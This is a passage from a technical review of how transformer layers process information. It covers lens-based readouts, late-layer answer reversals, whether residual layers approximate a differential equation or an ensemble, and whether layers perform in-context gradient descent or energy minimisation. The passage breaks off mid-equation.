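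This also affects their finding about parts of speech. When the final prediction was a determiner, such as "the", it first ranked top at about layer 5 on average, compared with close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But if the lens predicts "the" by default, it will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the".

This problem affects their results for factual answers less, because names are rarely among the most common tokens. When Pythia 6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict.

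Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while a model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the vector in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later layers.

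Before the switch, the remaining layers can still collect the right options from the surrounding text, and after it the vector determines which kind of answer the model gives. The tuned lens showed a similar pattern, in which the valid options rose to the top first and the choice between them came later. It located the switch well in three of the models but not in Llama 3 8B. The switch suggests that layers do different jobs at different depths, which we would not expect if they all refined the prediction in the same way.

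### Harder problems don't use more layers

Csordás and colleagues, who found that updates become relatively small halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, also tested how its layers depend on one another. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the model's output about as much. When they skipped a layer only for earlier tokens, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few at the very top.

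They conclude that the second half of the model mostly adjusts the probabilities of the current prediction, with layers working largely independently of one another. Logit lens results support this. From about the midpoint, the lens's distribution moves towards the final one, and their top five tokens overlap more and more. This evidence is less convincing than the skipping experiments, because the lens has to match the output at the last layer and may fail in the early layers.

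If models solved problems step by step through their layers, harder problems should use deeper ones. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l) on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

They computed it for 20 problems at each difficulty level of a mathematics benchmark, and for 20 questions at each number of "hops" (the facts a question links together). It did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

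Another experiment replaced one token's state at a chosen layer with an average, uninformative state. If the answer didn't change, later layers no longer needed that token. In a multi-step calculation, the Llama models needed all the numbers until about the middle layer, and the numbers used in later steps were needed no deeper than those used in earlier steps. A model that passed the result of each step to the next would need the later numbers at deeper layers.

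Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to gather information separately, and later layers combined it. Csordás and colleagues also found that transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this. But when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, it made little difference to most of the examples they examined.

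These findings are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues. How early a lens can read a token depends largely on how predictable the token is, whereas the depth score measures which layers affect later computation. For example, a lens may be able to read "City" at layer 12 while the remaining layers still adjust its probability.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that layers solve problems in order. It reports that when Llama 3 was given multi-hop questions, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of this song?", the final answer (the mother) was often readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer (the singer). This happened more often as the number of hops grew. However, the decoding method could have missed an intermediate answer that was present in another form.

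Steady improvement with depth also seems to depend on training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) compares small 12-layer models trained on different amounts of synthetic data. With more data, the correct answer rose quickly in the ranking from about layer 5 and kept rising until the last layer. With the least data, it rose later and fell back in layers 11 and 12.

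### When late layers reverse an answer

Late reversals like the one in the five-layer example also occur in real models. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models prompts containing up to 40 examples of a classification task. In some prompts, every example was mislabeled according to a consistent rule. Measured with the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was about the same with wrong labels as with correct ones. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones.

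Over 14 datasets with wrong labels in the prompt, the full GPT-J model averaged 37.4% accuracy. Removing every layer after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads from those layers gave 47.6%, while removing only the MLPs gave 38.0%. This suggests that attention in the later layers caused most of the drop in accuracy by copying those labels.

Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task to find five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class, much as an induction head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong prompts by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect. The reversal is therefore part of the model's actual computation, at least in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX-20B, removing the late layers improved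 accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Whether such a reversal is an error depends on the task, since the late layers are following the pattern in the prompt. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text can change their predictions in late layers. When the image and text conflict, some of these changes replace a correct answer based on the image with a wrong one based on the text. But late changes also occur when the model answers correctly, so a late change alone doesn't identify a mistake.

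### Changes in confidence

Many components in the last layers change the model's confidence without changing its choice. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular sets of tokens, and suggests that they sharpen or calibrate the prediction at the end. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that these neurons were densest in the final layers of every model it examined. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in those layers.

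*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explains how another group, entropy neurons, can lower confidence. These neurons write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely affect any token's score directly. But they lengthen the state, and the final normalisation then shrinks its other components. If the length doubles, a gap of 2 between two tokens' scores becomes 1, and the leading token's probability falls from 88% to 73%. In Llama 2 7B, removing such neurons changed the model's confidence but rarely its top token.

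This mechanism can't explain the reversal in the five-layer example, because shrinking a gap of 2.2 never makes it negative. Something must also push the state towards B, as the label-copying heads do in GPT-J.

### Real reversals and artefacts of the lens

An apparent reversal in the prediction can also be an artifact of the logit lens. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's states, to detect word-order patterns in Greek. At around layer 22, the features that had predicted one class began to predict the other, so a probe trained on late layers gave inverted predictions on early ones. The logit lens likewise applies a late-layer readout to early states, so it could show the prediction changing when only the encoding has changed.

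The tuned lens can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the last layer in the five-layer example always subtracts 2.5 from the gap in sentences of a certain kind. A tuned lens trained on those sentences would learn to subtract 2.5 in advance, so it would show B already leading at layer 4 even though the last layer reverses the choice.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found signs of both problems while studying models that favour a wrong answer in their middle layers and correct it later. Deng used 278 pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail such as a negation, and measured how far the reading moved towards the wrong answer. A tuned lens trained on similar prompts made this dip smaller, while one trained on general text restored it.

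Deng also inserted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and let the model finish its computation. These states often led the model to the wrong answer, so the dip was not just a product of the lens. For Llama, however, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 in this test, so Deng concludes that the lens exaggerated it.

Deng then tested whether late layers correct the error by removing the updates of the last 15% of layers in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Accuracy on the negation prompts fell only from 98% to 95%. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% of the answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest dips. On a separate set of prompts about who did what to whom, 29.3% of answers changed in the large-dip third and 3.4% in the small-dip third. The last layers correct some answers, but most answers with large dips stayed the same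 without them, so much of the correction must happen earlier.

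## Is a trained transformer a discretised differential equation?

A differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes at each moment, and its solution is a continuous path. Computers approximate such paths with many short steps, and the simplest method has the same form as the residual update. If a trained transformer approximated a continuous path, researchers could study one smooth flow instead of a separate map for each of 32 or 80 layers. The evidence so far suggests, though not conclusively, that ordinary language models don't work this way.

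### Euler's method

Suppose a state x changes at the rate dx/dt = F(x, t). Euler's method treats the rate as constant for a short time γ, takes a step, and then computes the rate again:

x(t + γ) ≈ x(t) + γF(x(t), t)

The solution of dx/dt = −x starting from x = 1 is 0.368 at time 1. Four Euler steps of length 0.25, each multiplying the state by 0.75, give 0.316. Eight steps of length 0.125, each multiplying it by 0.875, give 0.344. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error, from 0.051 to 0.024. This is typical of Euler's method, because halving the step length cuts the error per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps.

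A residual layer matches an Euler step if its update f_l(h) equals γF(h, t_l), with depth in place of time. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017), Weinan E discussed using continuous dynamical systems to represent the functions that machine learning models learn. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Haber and Ruthotto added an explicit step size to a simplified residual network. Their stability analysis requires weights that change slowly with depth, so they proposed a training penalty on abrupt changes between layers.

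Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the layers with an ordinary differential equation (ODE). In their "neural ODE", a network computes the rate F, and a standard solver evaluates F as many times as needed to reach a chosen numerical accuracy. On handwritten digits, this model had an error rate of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a small residual network with almost three times as many parameters.

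Lu, Li and colleagues extended the idea to transformers in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (2019). They treat tokens as particles, attention as the interaction between them, and the MLP as a force on each particle separately. Applying attention and then the MLP corresponds to Lie–Trotter splitting, a method that solves two parts of a differential equation in turn.

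Lu and colleagues then used a more accurate splitting method, which led to a layer with half an MLP step, a full attention step and another half MLP step. This "Macaron Net" was more accurate than a transformer with the same number of parameters on every task they tried. However, the splitting method is more accurate only if each part of the equation is solved accurately enough. Macaron Net takes a single Euler step for each part, so its error is of the same order as the original method's. Its better results are therefore weak evidence that either network approximates a flow.

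### Why the equation's form proves nothing

One can write any rule for changing a state as the old state plus a change. Flipping the sign of x, for instance, means adding −2x, which is one Euler step of length 1 for dx/dt = −2x. Starting from x = 1, the Euler step jumps to −1, while the exact solution falls to 0.135 over the same interval and never becomes negative.

In a similar example, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022, *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*) trained a 300-layer residual network to turn a number x into −x²/2, and the trajectories of different inputs crossed. Solutions of a well-behaved differential equation never cross, because two states that coincide at one moment must have the same past and future.

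Lu and colleagues define γF as whatever attention adds and γG as whatever the MLP adds, so their match between transformers and differential equations holds by definition, even for a transformer with random weights.

A meaningful claim has to say what happens as networks get deeper. In a network with L layers, the updates should have the form

f_l(h) = (1/L) F(h, l/L)

where F stays the same as L grows and varies smoothly. Each update must therefore shrink like 1/L, so doubling the depth halves it. Neighbouring layers must also compute nearly the same function, and the difference between them, before the factor of 1/L, must shrink like 1/L too. Smoothly varying weights are enough to ensure this. Nothing in a standard transformer guarantees either condition. It usually has no built-in factor of 1/L, and its layers start training with independent random weights.

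### When a network follows its equation

Sander and colleagues proved a limit on how far a residual network can stray from a differential equation that matches it at every layer:

distance ≤ C(e^K − 1) / (2KL)

K measures how strongly the rate F depends on the state, and C is the largest acceleration along the path. The L in the denominator makes the distance vanish in very deep networks only if C grows more slowly than L. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, F changes by that amount within a time of 1/L. Its rate of change is then proportional to L, and so is C, which cancels the L in the denominator.

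Two of their examples show that this can happen. In one, layer n adds n/L to the state, with n running from 0 to L − 1. In total, the network adds (L − 1)/2 and the differential equation adds L/2, so the final gap is 1/2 for any number of layers L.

In the other example, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds its squared weight divided by L, so the network adds 1 in total. A differential equation also needs weights between the layers. If the weight moves steadily from 1 to −1, it passes through zero and its square averages 1/3, so the equation adds only 1/3.

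This second gap depends on how one interpolates between layers. If one interpolated the updates instead of the weights, every update would be 1/L and the equation would agree with the network exactly. A finite stack of layers has no unique differential equation, and irregular weights don't always produce irregular updates. For example, reordering the hidden entries of an MLP changes its matrices but not its output.

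Sander and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can keep neighbouring layers close in linear networks, where each update is a matrix times the state. The initial loss and weights must be small, and neighbouring layers must start within a distance proportional to 1/L of each other. They then stay that close during training because they receive similar gradients. If the starting weights also approach a smooth function of depth as L grows, the network approaches a differential equation, with an error proportional to 1/L. The theorem doesn't cover attention or nonlinear MLPs, and it doesn't show that training would smooth out layers that start with unrelated weights.

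A practical test is to run a network backwards by subtracting each layer's update. The update has to be computed from the layer's output, because its input is unknown, but if the steps are small enough, this nearly recovers the network's input. In the example dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, four forward steps of size 0.25 reach 0.316, and four backward steps from there return to 0.77. With eight steps of size 0.125, the forward run reaches 0.344 and the backward run returns to 0.88.

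Sander and colleagues tried to train a 101-layer image network using states recovered this way for a stage of 23 blocks, but the training failed. The method worked for fine-tuning a network with 100 blocks per stage, where all the blocks in a stage started with the same weights. However, recovering the states requires small updates but not similar neighbouring layers, so success wouldn't prove that a network follows a smooth path.

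### Layers as an ensemble

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed a different reading. In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined, so that their individual errors partly cancel. Veit and colleagues expanded the residual equation, which for two layers gives

h(3) = h(1) + f_1(h(1)) + f_2(h(1) + f_1(h(1)))

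If f_2 were linear, the last term would split into f_2(h(1)) and f_2(f_1(h(1))). There would then be four paths from input to output: one that skips both layers, one through each layer alone and one through both. With n layers there would be 2ⁿ paths, and removing a layer would leave half of them intact. Real layers are nonlinear, so the paths don't separate this neatly.

Veit and colleagues tested the idea on a 110-layer image network made of 54 blocks. Removing most single blocks had no noticeable effect, and the error rate rose smoothly as they removed or shuffled more blocks. It was still only about 20% with ten blocks removed. Most of the gradient during training came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, so they concluded that the network works mainly through its short paths.

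*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested whether width could replace depth. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block misclassified 6.42% of the images in a standard test, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters.

These results also fit a smooth flow. If every update is small, removing one changes the output only a little. Merging ten neighbouring Euler steps into one step ten times as long is less accurate but can still come close to the original path. Tests of whether a language model's layers are interchangeable are ambiguous in the same way. To tell an ensemble from a flow, researchers need to know whether successive updates point the same way and how quickly errors fall as the number of layers grows.

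### Three ways to use depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured both in language models. They distinguish three ways in which a model might use its layers:

- compositional assembly, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those below, and a deeper model adds new levels
- procedural assembly, in which layers are steps along a smooth path, and a deeper model takes smaller steps
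- ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar but imperfect estimates of the same overall change, and a deeper model averages more of them

When Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, processed about 2 million tokens of web text, its first and last layers each turned a token's state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by roughly 25 degrees each.

A principal component analysis of these angles showed two clusters of tokens. For 99.6% of tokens, the state turned by similar amounts throughout the middle layers. For the other 0.4%, it stopped turning early, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. They argue that under compositional assembly, simpler tokens should need fewer layers, so many more states should have stopped early. But a state can keep turning after the model has done the important computation, and an average over 2 million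 tokens would hardly show the two steps of an induction head.

In Pythia models with more layers (L), each middle layer turned the state less on average, roughly in proportion to 1/L. This meets the first condition for a differential equation, at least for the state's direction, but it is also consistent with the layers acting as an ensemble.

The second condition looks less likely to hold. Along a smooth path, each update should point in almost the same direction as the one before. For example, if the direction turned by 180 degrees over 24 layers, successive updates would be only about 8 degrees apart. In Pythia, the angles were large and neighbouring updates were weakly correlated, similar to what Di Sipio and colleagues found in BERT.

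### How the loss falls with depth

The ensemble and smooth-path readings also predict that adding layers reduces the loss at different rates. In an ensemble, each of the L layers contributes an error proportional to 1/L. If these errors are independent, they add up to about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls like 1/L.

On a smooth path, each Euler step has an error proportional to 1/L². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √L × 1/L² = 1/L^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/L³. If they all point the same way, as they do for dx/dt = −x, they add up to about 1/L, and the loss falls as 1/L².

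To compare these predictions with real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the equation

loss = a/width^α + b/depth^β + c/data^δ + constant

The fit used 203 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla study, which measured how a language model's loss depends on its size and training data. The fitted depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 with the first and last layers excluded from the count. Both values are close to the ensemble's prediction of 1 and well below 2 or 3.

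The effects of depth and width on the loss are hard to separate in these data because the wider Chinchilla models were usually deeper too. Depth rose roughly as width^0.67, so a width term with the fitted exponent of 0.98 also falls like 1/depth^1.5, which is close to how the depth term behaves. The uncertainty in β is also unclear. When Liu and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamples of the same data, β averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, much less than the ±0.3 of the main fit.

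### Teachers and students

Liu and colleagues also trained small networks on problems where they knew whether the underlying path was smooth. A 128-layer teacher network turned random inputs into probability distributions, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce them. All the networks had residual connections, normalisation and MLPs, but no attention.

When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its states followed a smooth path, and its students' exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training, as long as the teacher's distributions were not too sharply peaked. When each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, its path resembled a random walk and its students' exponent stayed near 1. These students also resembled Pythia in that their states turned evenly from layer to layer, the turns shrank like 1/L, and successive updates were nearly perpendicular.

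In another experiment, each student block first estimated the midpoint of its step, a standard way to improve on Euler's method. This raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it near 1 with the random one, as we would expect if only the smooth teacher's students were approximating a continuous path.

However, an exponent near 1 doesn't rule out a smooth path. Students of the smooth teacher also had exponents near 1 early in training, when errors in learning each step outweighed the error of Euler's method. If the teacher's distributions were sharply peaked, training was so slow that the exponent was still near 1 at the end. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they were interested in fully trained models. But training of large language models often ends while the loss is still falling, and many next-token distributions are sharply peaked. Poorly learned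 steps along a smooth path could therefore also produce the Chinchilla result.

The weak correlation between Pythia's updates makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even the smooth teacher's students had successive updates that were far from parallel, though closer to parallel than those of the random teacher's students. The experiment also left out attention, which removes all interaction between tokens and makes the results less informative about language models.

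Ensemble averaging is possible even if layers do different jobs. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the landmark's name and restored one internal state at a time. The model recovered the answer "Seattle" when the restored state was at the landmark's tokens in an earlier group of layers, or at "downtown" in a later group. This is one prompt in one model, but the result agrees with Gupta and colleagues' evidence that layers at different depths do different jobs.

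### Models built to be continuous

*Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) built continuity into the model by training networks that take a depth t and output the attention and MLP weights for that depth. Attention and the MLP act on the same state, and the model adds their outputs together, so each layer is an Euler step by design.

On a large set of web pages, this model had a perplexity of 15.43, compared with 15.64 for a GPT model with the same number and width of layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. With a Llama-style design of about a billion parameters, the figures were 9.68 and 10.17. A model with smoothly varying weights can therefore model language well. But the networks that generate the weights add many parameters, and the medium-sized version had up to 1.86 billion, compared with 345 million for the corresponding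 GPT model. Using the same weights at every layer worked much worse, raising a small model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 23 to 36.

Because the weights are defined at every depth, one can change the number of steps after training. Tong and colleagues trained models with 18 steps and fine-tuned them with 9, 12, 18 or 24. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the 24-step version performed about as well as a GPT model that had 24 layers from the start. But fine-tuning can adapt a model to its new step length. If 18 steps already followed the continuous path closely, switching to 24 without further training would barely change the output.

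Running that test on an ordinary transformer would require inventing weights for the depths between its layers. Tong and colleagues instead compared the eigenvalues of the attention matrices across layers. The eigenvalues changed smoothly in their own model but showed no clear pattern in ordinary GPT models. This is some evidence against smoothness in ordinary models, though the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third attention head in one layer need not correspond to the third in the next.

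Other researchers take ordinary models and apply a continuous description afterwards. In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which attention drives all token vectors towards zero, and others under which the vectors grow without limit. They assumed the same attention weights at every depth and left out MLPs and normalisation. Their results held in a 24-layer model whose weights they had constrained to meet the conditions, and in GPT-2 after they removed its MLPs and normalisation. Neither check used an ordinary transformer with all its parts in place.

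Whether tokens cluster can depend on the assumption that weights are constant across depth. Tong and colleagues simulated 40 tokens moving in three dimensions under attention alone. The tokens gathered into clusters when the weights were constant, but stayed apart when the weights grew rapidly with depth, as they had in the trained model.

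## Do layers carry out the steps of an optimisation algorithm?

An optimisation algorithm starts from a guess and changes it step by step to lower some quantity, such as an error. Layers also change a state step by step, and researchers have made two claims about what they might be lowering. One is that the layers fit a small model to examples in the prompt, so the error on those examples falls with depth. The other is that the layers lower an energy, which is a function of the state. The architecture and weights define this function, and it is the same for every task. Neither claim follows from the finding that updates point slightly down the gradient of the next-token loss, because that loss depends on the token that actually comes next, which the model hasn't seen.

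### One gradient step as attention

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The best-understood case is linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow a rule y = w·x, and the model has to predict y for a new input, the query x_q, without being given w.

Gradient descent would solve this by lowering the squared error on the examples:

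L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for the query is then

w·x_q = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

An attention head without the softmax, known as linear attention, computes the same sum. It takes the dot product of the query with each example and adds up the values y_i, weighted by the results.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned this match into a set of weights for a whole layer. Each token holds one example, with x and y side by side. The key and query matrices select x, the value matrix selects y, and the head writes only to the y entry. Every layer subtracts from each y the part that the latest step explains, so the next layer works on the errors that remain. The query's y entry starts at zero and collects the prediction with a minus sign, which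 the output step reverses.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), η is 0.2 and the query is 3. The first layer predicts 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3, and later layers move towards the correct answer, 6:

| Layers applied | Implied w | Remaining errors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

No token stores w, which is only implicit in the errors. Every layer applies the same rule, so the system is autonomous. Its fixed point is the state with zero error. Each layer multiplies the errors by 1 − (η/N) Σ x_i², which is 0.5 here. With η = 1 the factor would be −1.5, and the predictions would overshoot 6 by more at each layer.

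Other constructions implement more elaborate algorithms. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024), Giannou, Yang and colleagues construct transformers that approximate Newton's method for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In *Transformers with Signatures* (2026), each layer approximates one step of an algorithm that fits a regression with few nonzero coefficients. Attention takes the gradient step, and the MLP shrinks the coefficients and sets small ones to zero. All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

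### What small models learn when trained on regression

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples in ten dimensions. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones, in that averaging the two after a correction for scale left the loss unchanged. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, the predictions diverged, because the layer had learned a step size best for a single step. When they scaled its updates down to 75%, the error fell steadily for 50 steps.

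Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the widest direction barely changes the fit in the narrowest. The trained models behaved like a variant that also rescales the inputs at each layer to even out these differences. Matching the behaviour of a five-layer model with separate weights for each layer required tuning two numbers per layer, and averaging the weights no longer worked. The evidence that ordinary stacks carry out several steps of descent is therefore weaker than the evidence for a single step.

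The match also depends on the simplified setting. A single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step. When x and y came as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seems to have copied each y next to its x, leaving only the second layer to take a step. The first head of an induction circuit similarly copies information about the previous token.

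Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one gradient step is the best that a single linear layer can do on such problems, provided that the step is preconditioned. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix that rescales its directions. If the inputs have variance λ_i in direction i and the prompt has n examples, the best factor for that direction is proportional to

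1 / [ (n+1)λ_i/n + (1/n) Σ λ_k ]

With many examples, this approaches 1/λ_i, which cancels the differences between directions. With few examples, the second term makes the steps smaller. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues found preconditioned descent at certain critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, but didn't prove that these are the best solutions.

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied models that repeat one linear layer. They proved that, among the restricted weights they considered, the best solution takes one preconditioned step of gradient descent per loop, and that training comes close to this solution when the inputs vary equally in all directions. But the theorem on the best solution requires 8Ld²/√n to be at most 1/4^L, where L is the number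 of loops, d the number of dimensions and n the number of examples in the prompt. With two loops and ten dimensions, the prompt would need at least about 655 million examples.

The theorem also doesn't show whether the extra steps help. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that the theorem's upper bound on the loss is higher than the loss a single step can reach, but the actual loss may be far below that bound.

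### Faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained GPT-2-style models, with softmax and MLPs, on the same kind of problem. They retrained the readout at each layer and compared the resulting predictions with known algorithms. The predictions improved much faster than gradient descent and kept pace with iterative Newton, which solves the regression by improving an estimate M of the inverse of S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ:

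M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k) S M(k)

In the example above, S is 5 and the correct M is 0.2. Starting from a prediction of 3, Newton's method gives 4.5, 5.625 and 5.977, while gradient descent gives 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. Newton's method squares the relative error at each step, whereas gradient descent halves it. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and that some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

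This comparison is stronger evidence for a rate of improvement than for a particular algorithm. A retrained readout can perform some of the computation itself, as with the tuned lens. Fu and colleagues also note later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached the same rate.

Two further experiments make it harder to defend the claim that layers literally carry out optimisation steps. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer learned to solve problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. Its accuracy fell sharply when the targets came from an unfamiliar distribution, although gradient descent handles that change well. The tiny model in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) mainly used an exact formula that relies on layer normalisation, so it had no successive steps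 to find. For the two examples above, dividing Σ x_i y_i by Σ x_i² gives the correct w directly, as 10/5 = 2.

### Do pretrained language models do this?

Researchers trained all of these models on the same task they then tested. Language models instead learn to predict ordinary text, and in-context learning appears without anyone training for it specifically. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argued that results from models trained on the test task therefore don't carry over to language models, and tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

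One of their arguments is that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer small entries. But the number of zeros depends on the arbitrary choice of axes for the residual stream, so counting them can't settle the question.

Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so their order doesn't matter. LLaMA's predictions depended heavily on the order of eight examples. Order affected them more than it affected the predictions of copies fine-tuned on the same examples with optimisers that can be sensitive to order. But causal attention weakens the comparison, because an example's token can only attend to earlier examples. Even the constructed weights would therefore generally give order-dependent answers from the second layer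 on.

Shen and colleagues also compared the model's ten most likely tokens with the examples in the prompt to its ten most likely after fine-tuning on those examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. On a news classification task, the model reached 42% accuracy after fine-tuning on eight examples. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt.

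These results are evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model itself. They are weaker evidence about whether it is equivalent to fine-tuning a small model implicit in the activations, because nobody knows which weights correspond to that model. Shen and colleagues tried the value matrix of a single layer and acknowledge that they couldn't search all the alternatives. They suggest that the model may recognise a familiar task instead of fitting a new rule. That would be consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that heads which encode the task matter more for in-context learning than induction heads do.

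A more recent line of work makes a claim that does hold for pretrained models, but it is a different claim. Let a be the attention output at the query without the examples, and a′ the output with them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that changing the first MLP matrix W by

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

has the same effect on the layer's output as putting the examples in the prompt. This follows from multiplying out (W + ΔW)a, which gives Wa′. They then add the examples one token at a time and write the sequence of changes as gradient descent.

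The steps in this account run along the prompt, not through the layers, and ΔW differs for each query. Dherin and colleagues also concede that any sequence of additions can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The result holds even for random weights, so it can't show that a model has learned to learn. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to later layers and layer normalisation, but tests it only on simple regression.

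### Why an energy rules out cycles

The claim that layers lower an energy applies even when the prompt contains no examples. An energy E assigns a number to every state. If each step lowers E unless the state is already at a fixed point, the state cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier state would require E to rise. Under mild further conditions, the state also settles. Knowing that a transformer's layers had such an energy would therefore tell us a great deal about the transformer.

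If the steps are too large, updates can have the form of gradient descent on a function E without lowering E. For example, if E = x²/2 and the step size is 2, each step turns x into −x. A state that starts at 1 then alternates between 1 and −1, and E stays at 1/2.

The energy must also be the same at every step. If one layer halves the state's distance to 1 and the next halves its distance to −1, a state that starts at −1/3 moves to 1/3 and then back to −1/3. Each layer lowers its own energy, but the state cycles if the pair repeats. In a standard transformer every layer has its own weights, so the energy normally differs between layers.

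### From associative memory to attention

The best-known link between attention and energy comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns and retrieve the one closest to a given state. In the modern version, with the stored patterns x_i as the columns of a matrix X, the energy is (up to a constant)

E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β x_i·ξ)

where β controls how sharply the network distinguishes between patterns. A gradient step of size 1 gives the update

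ξ → X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

If the stored patterns are 1 and −1 and β is 4, one update moves a state of 0.5 to 0.964, nearly retrieving the pattern 1, and a second moves it to 0.999. The update is an attention head's weighted average, with the state as the query and the patterns as keys and values. On this basis, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that an attention layer performs one step of energy minimisation.

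That conclusion is too strong for the layers of a standard transformer. They add the average to the old state instead of replacing it, and they transform it with learned matrices first. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, worked out which matrices would make the residual update an exact gradient step. For a head with attention weights α_j, the update and the energy's downhill direction are

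update: W_Oᵀ Σ α_j W_V h_j

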